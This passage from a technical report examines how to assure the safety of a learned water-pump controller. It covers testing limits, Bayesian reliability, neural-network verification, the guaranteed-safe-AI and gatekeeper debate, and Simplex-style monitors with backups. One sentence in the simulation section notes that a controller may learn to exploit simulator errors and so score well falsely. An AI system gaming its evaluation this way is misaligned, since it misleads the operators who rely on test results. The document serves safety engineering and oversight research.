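| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 680 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 6,800 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |

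Under the annex, the evidence should be enough to support the strictest failure rate in each band. The eight-month test supports a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, which is only the least strict rate in the SIL 1 band. The backup looks easier to test because it acts on demand, and the company could run 300 starts.

The annex is only informative, so a supplier can meet the standard without this testing. In practice, the standard mostly recommends stricter development practices at higher levels. It is uncertain whether those practices deliver the failure rates in the table. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it astonishing that users of the standard still had not agreed how much dependability anyone could claim for a system built that way.

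### What the testing rule assumes

Daniels and Tudor object to the rule itself because it treats each hour of operation as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, even though software retains data from earlier runs and its surroundings change. In one of their examples, a program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter. The first 65,535 runs succeed, but the 65,536th is certain to produce a wrong output because the counter returns to zero.

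This fault would be a particular problem for the pumping company. A controller that decides once a minute makes its 65,536th decision after 45 days. If all 50 sites started together, they would by then have run for a total of about 54,600 hours without a failure, enough under the rule to support a failure rate of one in 18,000 hours. All 50 would then fail in the same minute. Running more copies would not reveal the fault sooner, because every copy contains the same counter. An eight-month trial that starts in spring would also miss winter conditions.

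Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers who were sceptical of software reliability figures, nevertheless gave a good reply to part of the objection. They accepted that a program is either correct or incorrect, but pointed out that its inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures can look random even though the faults are fixed. This justifies using a probability when the test inputs resemble those in service, but not adding up hours from sites that share a calendar, a weather system and a software version as though each hour were independent.

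Keeping to one version is a heavier burden for a learned controller than for ordinary software. If the company retrains its model every month, fifty sites give at most 36,500 hours on any version, which supports a rate of about one failure in 12,000 hours. The testing rule alone will not support a stronger claim for the version in use, however many years the company continues this way.

### The two arguments of 1993

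Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, failures would be 10 billion hours apart on average. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and observing it would still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

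Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could save time by finding and fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement, a method called reliability growth modeling. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended a curve fitted to the data and estimated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates favor the method because Butler and Finelli assumed, for the sake of argument, that the curve would hold indefinitely, as it had fitted the early data well.

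Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Their main argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer with no useful prior knowledge who has seen *T* hours without a failure should give the next *t* hours a probability of

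*T* / (*T* + *t*)

of also passing without one. The chance of surviving as long again is therefore one half. After its eight-month test, the pumping company has *T* = 300,000. A full year at 50 sites is 438,000 hours, so the chance that the company gets through it without a failure is only 41 per cent. This is compatible with the testing rule, because a rate well below one in 100,000 hours would still produce failures at that scale.

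Stronger claims need other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could supply enough. If *n* earlier projects by the same method all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Real projects differ from one another, so even this estimate is probably too favourable.

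The limit on what anyone can assure depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, and it can change. Readers sometimes cite the 1993 article as though it set a fixed numerical limit, which Littlewood and Strigini denied in 2011. Their argument therefore allows strong claims about a simple backup, but gives strong reason to doubt equally strong claims about complicated software supported only by testing.

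### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this program contains no dangerous fault", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will keep working without failure.

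A simple version shows what the method adds. Let *θ* be the confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. If it does have faults, they cause failures at some unknown rate *λ*. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*λ*(*T* + *t*))] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*λT*)].

The assessor then picks the *λ* that minimises this. The worst value lies between the extremes, because a very high rate would have shown up in the test and a very low one would do little harm afterwards.

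With 90 per cent confidence before the company's test that the software is free of faults, the worst-case probability of no failure in the next full year after the test is about 97 per cent. This worst case occurs at a failure rate of about one in 470,000 hours. With 50 per cent prior confidence, the probability is 79 per cent. With no prior confidence, the guaranteed probability is zero however long the test, because the method then allows failure rates high enough to cause failures in any future year. Testing can therefore strengthen a reasonable prior belief that the software is free of faults, but cannot replace it.

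Confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours would not be enough. In the worst case, the rate would be at that limit, and the company would expect more than four failures a year.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions experience with previous similar systems as one possible source of the 90 per cent. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a record of eight similar programs, all free of dangerous faults, would justify exactly that figure. A maker of fixed-rule pump controllers might have such a record, although it would be hard to show that all eight were free of such faults. For a learned controller, the belief that it has no faults is harder even to state, because "no fault" has a clear meaning only for the requirements that engineers have written down.

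Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow one failure to make the next more or less likely, but the assessor must then state their confidence in each kind of dependence. Other methods apply evidence from the old version of the software to the new one if the assessor believes the new version is at least as good. That belief is in doubt for a controller that is retrained every month.

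Staged deployment limits the harm while evidence accumulates. The operational-data paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which conservative predictions for a limited future period determine how far deployment may expand. The water company could run a new model at one site, then five, then 50. This reduces the number of towns exposed to an early fault but not the hours needed to support the final claim.

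### Rare-event simulation

Butler and Finelli noted that slow systems avoid much of the difficulty if a computer can test them faster than real time. They thought this would seldom help, because slow systems tend to do more work for each input and checking the answers also takes time. A pump controller may be an exception. If it makes one decision a minute, and a computer takes a tenth of a second to simulate each decision and its effects, simulating 300,000 hours of operation takes three weeks. Three billion hours would take 570 years on one machine, or about seven months on 1,000 machines.

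Rare-event simulation reduces the work further by making failures common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the pumping site's level sensor exceeds its error limit when it reads more than 400 cubic metres too high, and its error follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres. The probability of exceeding the limit is then about one in 32,000, so ordinary simulation needs about 3 million draws to produce 100 such errors.

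In importance sampling, the engineer draws errors from a distribution centred on 400 instead, so that about half exceed the limit. The program then weights each draw by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. A draw of exactly 400 counts as about one three-thousandth of an ordinary draw. With these weights, 1,000 draws give a more precise answer than the 3 million did.

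Another technique, called splitting, suits events that build up over time. The program simulates many days and keeps those in which the tank falls to, say, 2,500 cubic metres. It makes copies of each from that moment, runs them on with new random inputs, and records the proportion that fall to 2,000. It repeats this down to the fire reserve and multiplies the proportions. If there are four stages and one in ten simulated days passes each, the probability of reaching the reserve is one in 10,000. Each stage needs only enough simulations to measure a one-in-ten event.

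These techniques reduce the random error of the estimate, but they do not remove errors in the simulator and often magnify them. In the splitting example, if the simulator makes each of the four stages 20 per cent less likely than it really is, the errors multiply and the final probability is too low by a factor of 2.4.

The sensor example is worse. If engineers estimate the standard deviation by comparing the sensor with a dipstick 50 times, the estimate is only accurate to within about 20 per cent, so an estimate of 100 cubic metres could mean a true value anywhere from 80 to 120. At 80, the chance of an error above 400 is one in 3.5 million. At 120, it is one in 2,300, about 1,500 times higher. Running more simulations won't narrow that gap. More dipstick readings would, but only if the errors follow a normal distribution. The errors of a sticking sensor don't, and sticking is probably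 the more likely cause of a 400-cubic-metre error.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each result is correct. A controller trained in the same simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and a test in that simulator would count this as good performance.

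### Verifying a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with a simple non-linear step after each layer. The most common step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the calculation is explicit, a computer can sometimes prove what the network will do for every input in a region, which testing cannot do when the region contains infinitely many inputs.

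The engineer gives the verifier the network, a region of inputs and a property the output must have. The pumping site's requirement can be written this way: inflow must exceed forecast demand when the tank is low near the peak. The region is every tank level between 3,000 and 3,500 cubic metres within two hours of the peak, combined with every plausible value of the other inputs. The verifier either proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A proof applies only inside the region. If the network also receives the electricity price and the region includes prices only up to yesterday's highest, tomorrow's price may fall outside it.

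Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. This is fast, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on an input *x* between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. If it splits the input region in half and treats each half separately, the range narrows to −0.5 to 0.5. Better verifiers also track how neurons depend on one another, and split the region only where the result is still unclear. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with each neuron that remains uncertain, so a small network can take longer to verify than a larger one.

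The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of recommended manoeuvres was too large for aircraft hardware, so researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check whether the networks had certain properties, such as keeping the score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier proved some properties, found violations of others and ran out of time on a few.

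Verifiers now handle much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest with 3,618 problems and 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. Vibecheck came second, and its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. Some of the networks were:

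| Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| Approximation of a neural-network controller | 4 | 203,000 |
| Power-grid calculations | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 150,000 | 138 million |

Verifiers may be able to prove little about a large network even if it appears in the contest. The organisers score each verifier against the best performer on each set of problems, so a winner may still leave many unsolved. The image classifier accounted for only 18 problems, and its proposers chose the inputs and properties. A pump controller with a dozen inputs would probably be closer in size to ACAS Xu, so size is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verifying it.

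Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Entrants in the competition lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a right one. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when entrants disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that shows it. If every entrant missed a violation, they could all receive full marks for the same false proof. Rounding is another source of error, since many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the real network runs on a computer with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may depend on the software that runs the network.

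### From the network to the control loop

Proving that a controller makes one decision correctly does little to establish that it will operate safely over a day of 1,440 decisions. An ACAS Xu network might give acceptable advice at every moment and still steer two aircraft together over a minute, because each manoeuvre changes the next input. To prove properties of the control loop, engineers must combine the network with a model of the physical process.

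They can start with every tank level that is possible at midnight, calculate every command the network might give, and use the water balance to find every level possible a minute later. They then repeat this for each minute of the day. The verifier has to round the range outwards at each step so that it doesn't miss a possible level, which means the range tends to grow. After enough steps it may include an empty tank, even if the real tank would never come close to empty.

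Proving that a property carries over from each step to the next avoids this growth. At the highest permitted demand of 1,600 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses at most 27 cubic metres in a minute. Suppose the pumps can deliver 1,600 an hour, and a verifier proves that the network commands at least this much whenever the level is between 3,000 and 3,027 cubic metres. If the tank starts the minute above 3,027, it cannot fall below 3,000 by the end. If it starts within the band, the inflow at least matches the demand. The level therefore stays above 3,000 for ever, and the verifier only has to examine one narrow region of the network's inputs.

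For more complicated systems, engineers look for a certificate, a mathematical function that shows the system will stay within safe limits or return to them. A Lyapunov function, for example, works like a measure of energy that decreases until the system settles. Certificates may be difficult to find but are usually easier to check, and researchers now train neural networks to propose them. The control certificates in the competition had at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs, so this work is still much smaller in scale than verifying image classifiers.

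The pumping proof assumes that the sensor is accurate, the pumps respond to commands, the main is intact and demand stays below 1,600. If the sensor sticks at 4,000, the network never receives an input from the verified band, and the tank can empty without contradicting the theorem.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their method has three parts: a formal specification of what counts as safe, a "world model" that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The aim is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

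The case for formal proof is strongest where testing can't provide enough evidence. No affordable test will show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, while a proof can cover every state in the model at once. Proofs have long been expensive to produce, but the rapid improvement of AI may remove that obstacle. Nobody has to trust the AI system that searches for a proof, because a small, well-understood program checks the result. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites some practical evidence from a US defence programme, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

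Ammann directs the UK programme that took up the idea, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in mid-2024, the programme aimed to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. In a revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also judges early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

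ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme's page describes eight projects, with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The programme's thesis lists water and wastewater operations among possible later applications but reports no verified controller for such a plant, so guaranteed safety for infrastructure remains a research aim.

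Critics object that the specification and the world model are unproved. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the point to guaranteed safe AI, which by their count addresses only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering. The missing steps include hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they consider among the hardest and most prone to failure. Topcu and colleagues likewise call the lack of clear requirements for autonomous systems a significant bottleneck for verification.

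The pumping proof shows that this objection is serious. Its specification requires only that the tank hold at least 3,000 cubic metres. A controller that always ran the pumps at full power would meet this requirement but flood the site. No verifier will identify the other limits that engineers have left out.

The proof is still useful despite this objection. Without it, the company has no obvious data for estimating how often a learned controller might let the tank run low. With it, provided that the proof is sound, the level can fall below 3,000 only if a sensor sticks, a pump fails to follow a command, a main bursts or demand exceeds 1,600. The company has maintenance records for most of these events. If each happens once in 200,000 hours, the tank runs low at most about once in 50,000 hours. That is far more often than once in a billion hours, but most of the remaining risk comes from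 parts that engineers already know how to duplicate or monitor.

How much a proof helps depends on the world model. For a program running on a known processor, people designed most of the relevant world and wrote down its rules, which may be why the best examples of proof come from software. A water tank is also fairly easy to model, because one equation describes its level and only a few things can disturb it. A power grid has far more interacting parts, and a city street includes people whose behaviour nobody can bound with confidence. Success with seL4 is therefore weak evidence that proof would work as well for a driverless bus, and somewhat better evidence that it would for a pumping station.

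Supporters of the approach accept much of this. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme is meant to help people examine them. The thesis also proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. At the pumping site, a monitor could check every hour that the change in tank level equals the water pumped in minus the water drawn out. A stuck sensor would soon fail that check, and the backup controller could take over. Placing more confidence in the combination than in its parts would still require a separate argument.

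Neither side has good data on how often proofs mislead. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. A public record of such cases and their causes would help settle the dispute. Better tools would be the remedy if most of the cases came from faulty verifiers. But the history of aircraft accidents suggests that most would come from missing requirements or wrong assumptions, in which case cheaper proofs would leave most of the risk in place.

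## Can a simpler backup controller make an unproven one safe?

Testing alone cannot give the water company strong evidence that its learned controller is safe, and the company's proofs depend on sensors and pumps that can fail. Runtime assurance lets the company use the controller anyway. A small, well-understood part of the system monitors the process and switches control to a backup while recovery is still possible. This can make an unproven controller safe, but only against hazards that the monitor can detect, and only if the backup can still keep the process safe when it takes over.

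### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, by his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008), presents it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. The main controller performs well but has no safety guarantee, while the backup controller is simple enough to verify. A runtime monitor checks the state of the process and applies a switching rule to select the controller that drives the actuators.

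According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on critical equipment and update software while it ran. This suits the water company. Each time it retrains its model, the learned controller's test hours restart from zero, but the evidence for the monitor and the backup remains valid because neither has changed.

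Sorting a list is a simple example of the principle. A fast sorting program may contain bugs, so a checker confirms that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, a slower program that has been proven correct sorts the list again. The final list is correct whatever bugs the fast program has. Pumping is harder because bad pumping can't be undone, so the monitor has to act before the harm occurs.

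Let *S* be the set of acceptable states, here every tank level at or above the fire reserve of 1,000 cubic metres. The recoverable set *R* contains the states from which the backup, if it took over at once, would keep the system in *S* under every disturbance in the operating envelope. A state can be acceptable without being recoverable. At the start of the peak, a tank holding 1,100 cubic metres is above the reserve, but a backup that needs 15 minutes to start cannot keep it there. The switching rule is therefore:

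> The main controller keeps control only if, whatever it commands, the system will still be in *R* at the next check.

If the system starts in *R*, then at every check it either stays in *R* or the backup takes over while the system can still recover. This argument does not depend on how the main controller works, and it does not make that controller verifiable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold.

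Engineers seldom know *R* exactly, so they certify a smaller region that they can show lies inside it. The smaller this region is, the more often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge it by calculating the region for current conditions while the system runs and choosing among several backups. An engineer can do the calculation by hand for a tank, but it is much harder for a large system such as a power grid. Most methods for constructing safe controllers scale badly as the number of variables grows, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026).

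The company could avoid the problem by always running the backup, but a learned controller may perform better. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control tasks, a learned pump controller for a town's water network met demand and avoided overflow better than the default tank-level rules over 20 episodes. That experiment had no backup controller, so it measured only what a company might gain from using a learned controller.

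### The switching level at the pumping site

At the pumping site, the recoverable set comes down to a minimum tank level, and the worst time for a switch is the start of the peak. During the backup's 15-minute start, customers draw 400 cubic metres and nothing enters the tank. For the remaining 2.75 hours, they draw 1,600 an hour while the backup supplies 1,200, so the tank loses another 1,100. With the fire reserve, the site needs

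400 + 1,100 + 1,000 = 2,500 cubic metres.

The monitor reads the tank level once a minute. If the pumps have stopped, the tank can lose about 27 cubic metres between readings, so the monitor should switch at 2,527 cubic metres. The relay in the company's assurance case acts at 3,000, which leaves 473 cubic metres for errors in the level reading. The earlier error limit of 400 was stricter because it allowed five minutes to detect the fault.

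At other times of day, the backup can recover from a lower level. The table gives the minimum level that protects the fire reserve, excluding the allowance for the reading interval.

| When the switch occurs | Minimum level (cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| At least 6¼ hours before the peak | 1,250 |
| 4 hours before the peak | 1,700 |
| 2 hours before the peak | 2,100 |
| Start of the peak | 2,500 |
| 1 hour into the peak | 2,100 |
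| End of the peak | 1,250 |

A fixed level of 2,527 cubic metres is safe all day, but in the evening it would trigger the backup with more than 1,200 cubic metres to spare. Switching at the levels in the table would give the learned controller more room to wait for cheap electricity. However, those levels protect only the fire reserve. If the backup took over at 1,250 cubic metres a little over six hours before the peak, the reserve would remain intact, but the tank would not be back to 3,000 within 12 hours. The company needs higher switching levels to guarantee that refill as well.

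### When the demand forecast is wrong

These levels all depend on a prediction of demand. For a peak of *P* cubic metres an hour, the earlier drift formula without its five minutes for detection gives the amount that the backup needs above the fire reserve:

*P*/4 + 2.75(*P* − 1,200) = 3*P* − 3,300.

At 1,600 an hour this gives 1,500, as before. Suppose a heatwave raises the peak to 1,800. The backup now needs 2,100, so if a site switched at 2,500, its tank would fall to 400, well below the fire reserve. The monitor and the backup have both worked as designed, but a forecast error of 12.5 per cent has used 60 per cent of the reserve because the backup's output is fixed and the tank has to supply all the extra demand. With the relay set at 3,000, the reserve is secure up to a peak of about 1,757, just under 10 per cent above the forecast.

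Timing errors matter too, especially for a rule that follows the table. Suppose the backup takes over at 1,250 cubic metres when the peak is forecast to be ending, but heavy demand lasts another hour. The tank loses 400 cubic metres during the start and 300 in the next 45 minutes, which leaves 550. A fixed switching level would have prevented this. Giving the learned controller more freedom therefore makes the guarantee depend more on the forecast. If the learned controller also produces that forecast, the protection is no longer independent of that controller.

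The monitor could measure the flow out of the tank and raise the switching level when demand exceeds 1,600 cubic metres an hour. This helps only if the tank is still full enough. If the meter first shows 1,800 at the start of the peak, the site needs 3,100 cubic metres then and may not have them. Equipment wear also raises the level needed. If the backup's output has declined from 1,200 to 1,100 cubic metres an hour, the switching level needs to be 2,775 cubic metres before adding the reading allowance, so the company should update the level after each monthly trial.

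### Safety filters and control barriers

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its commands only when they would break a safety condition, and then as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The condition is that *h* may fall quickly when the system is far from the edge but must fall more slowly as the edge approaches, and may not fall at all once the system is there. In symbols, for some positive constant *α*,

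d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

Therefore *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it. The general form allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of *αh*, provided they are zero at the edge.

For the pumping site, let *h* be the tank volume *V* minus 3,000. The volume changes at a rate equal to the inflow *q* minus the demand *d*, so the filter requires

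*q* ≥ *d* − *α*(*V* − 3,000).

If *α* is 0.5 per hour and demand is 1,600 cubic metres an hour, the pumps must deliver at least 600 cubic metres an hour when the tank holds 5,000 cubic metres. The minimum rises to 1,100 when the tank holds 4,000, and to the full 1,600 when it holds 3,000. If the learned controller commands 900 when the tank holds 4,000, the filter raises the command to 1,100. It would not change a command of 1,300.

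The constant *α* determines how early the filter acts. At 2 per hour, the filter would not restrict the pumps until the tank fell below 3,800. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) observe that filters built from a set of safe states usually act only at the set's boundary. They convert such a set into a barrier with one adjustable constant. Their guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds. They also offer a faster, learned approximation of the filter, but the guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

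A filter avoids the 15 minutes without pumping that a switch to the backup would cause, but Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can introduce chattering, in which commands alternate rapidly. A filter also needs at least one permissible command in every state. If a pump failed and the site could deliver only 1,400 cubic metres an hour, no command would satisfy the condition at the edge during the peak.

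Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, had to solve a version of this problem for pumps that fill rooftop tanks. They score risk by how far the water level strays from a nominal level and how hard the pumps work. A learned controller may save energy and carbon as long as its accumulated risk *R* never exceeds that of a trusted rule, *R*†, by more than a chosen fraction *λ*:

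*R* ≤ (1 + *λ*)*R*†.

Mixing the two controllers' commands in fixed proportions cannot guarantee this if the learned advice can be arbitrarily bad. Adjusting the mixture every hour to stay within the remaining allowance can also fail, because once the learned controller has moved the tank away from the level the trusted rule would have produced, there may be no command that satisfies the limit. The algorithm therefore reserves part of the allowance, and reserves more as the two levels diverge. Yang and colleagues prove that the trusted rule's command is then always permissible.

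This guarantee is relative to the trusted rule and sets no minimum water level. The test building has tanks of 80 cubic metres with a nominal level of 40. Suppose the trusted rule is off the nominal level by 5 cubic metres in each of 24 hours, risk is the square of the deviation, and *λ* is 0.5. The day's allowance is then 900. A controller that had kept exactly to 40 until the last hour could end that hour 30 cubic metres below it without exceeding the allowance. The held-back allowance should prevent such a sudden drop, but an operator that needs a fire reserve would still want a fixed minimum level.

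Filters could be useful in power grids because grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller, and manufacturers may refuse to share the details of their algorithms. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives this reason for interest in filters, but still calls for basic research on the methods and applied research on their use in real power markets.

### Pairing a tested channel with one that may be perfect

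Two safety devices that each fail once in 1,000 demands may fail together more often than once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that causes one device to fail is more likely to make the other fail too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to estimate the risk of joint failure despite this dependence when one device is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults.

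The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its safety case required a probability of failure on demand no higher than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor could reasonably give a probability that its design was perfect, though nobody could be certain.

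Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about its design, which gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

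If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add 1 in 100,000 for causes that could make both channels fail, which gives about 2 in 100,000. By the earlier testing rule, testing the whole system to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence would take about 150,000 demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 to support A's failure rate.

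"Perfect" means that B will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, so a single such failure in testing disproves the claim and the developers must replace the channel. The formula applies only if the tests of A resemble real demands, and it leaves out hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately. The 1 in 100 figure is a judgement based on B's simplicity, its testing and any proofs. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

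An assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be independent, apart from the common causes already counted. Suppose an assessor believes that both figures are zero if the developers understood the requirements and twice the stated values if they did not, and considers the two cases equally likely. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average product is 1 in 50,000, double the original bound. Littlewood and Rushby credit Littlewood and Povyakalo with a method that avoids the independence assumption. It multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, so an assessor who is 95 per cent sure of A's figure and 90 per cent sure of B's can be at least 85 per cent sure of the product. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

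The Sizewell formula applies where either channel can put the system into a safe state. A waterworks has to keep running, and for such systems Littlewood and Rushby give a separate result. If a simple monitor watches a complex controller, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

*M* + *F* × *p*,

where *M* is the rate of failures from anything the two share, *F* is the controller's own failure rate and *p* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

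Suppose the pumping site's learned controller fails once in 12,000 hours, roughly what a month's testing across all sites could support, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 1.2 million hours. If the monitor works but the backup fails to start 1 time in 100, that adds another failure in 1.2 million hours. The level sensor that the controller and monitor share adds one more failure every 200,000 hours if it sticks that often. The total is one failure in 150,000 hours, and the shared sensor accounts for three-quarters of that rate.

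These figures also show the value of testing the backup. If it failed on 22 per cent of starts, which its twelve monthly trials cannot rule out, the total failure rate would rise to about one in 41,000 hours, and the backup would become the main source of failures.

### Needless switching

Littlewood and Rushby count an unnecessary activation as a failure in itself, which they call Type 2. At the pumping site, each one stops the flow into the tank for 15 minutes and relies on a backup that may not start. If the monitor switches unnecessarily once a week and 1 start in 100 fails, false alarms lead to a failed start about every two years. The learned controller, at one failure in 12,000 hours, fails about every 16 months. The monitor therefore prevents one interruption about every 16 months and causes another about every two years, unless the site can return control to the learned controller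 at once. That is possible after a false alarm because nothing is wrong with the learned controller.

A monitor can cause this kind of failure even when it works as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The plane really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the main instrument displays for a time. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the monitored property was a poor indicator of the fault, so a more reliable monitor would not have helped.

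Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. On an Airbus A340 flight to London in 2005, two engines stopped when their tanks ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device had measured the low level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. The two researchers would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and was unlikely to cause false alarms.

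The water company can likewise monitor the tank level, which is closer to what it wants to protect than pump speed is. An alarm on every sudden change in pump speed would often be wrong, because a learned controller's sudden changes may be appropriate. Returning control only at a higher tank level than the one that triggers the switch would prevent repeated switching around a single value. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

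### Recent experiments

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when a command is safe when given but later makes the task impossible. In their simulation, a car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They gave it faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, in 108 runs for each type of protection. Their own monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would endanger the car or the mission.

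| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Look-ahead, checking driving safety | 48% | 0% |
| Check of current mission state | 44% | 41% |
| Look-ahead, checking driving and mission | 73% | 59% |

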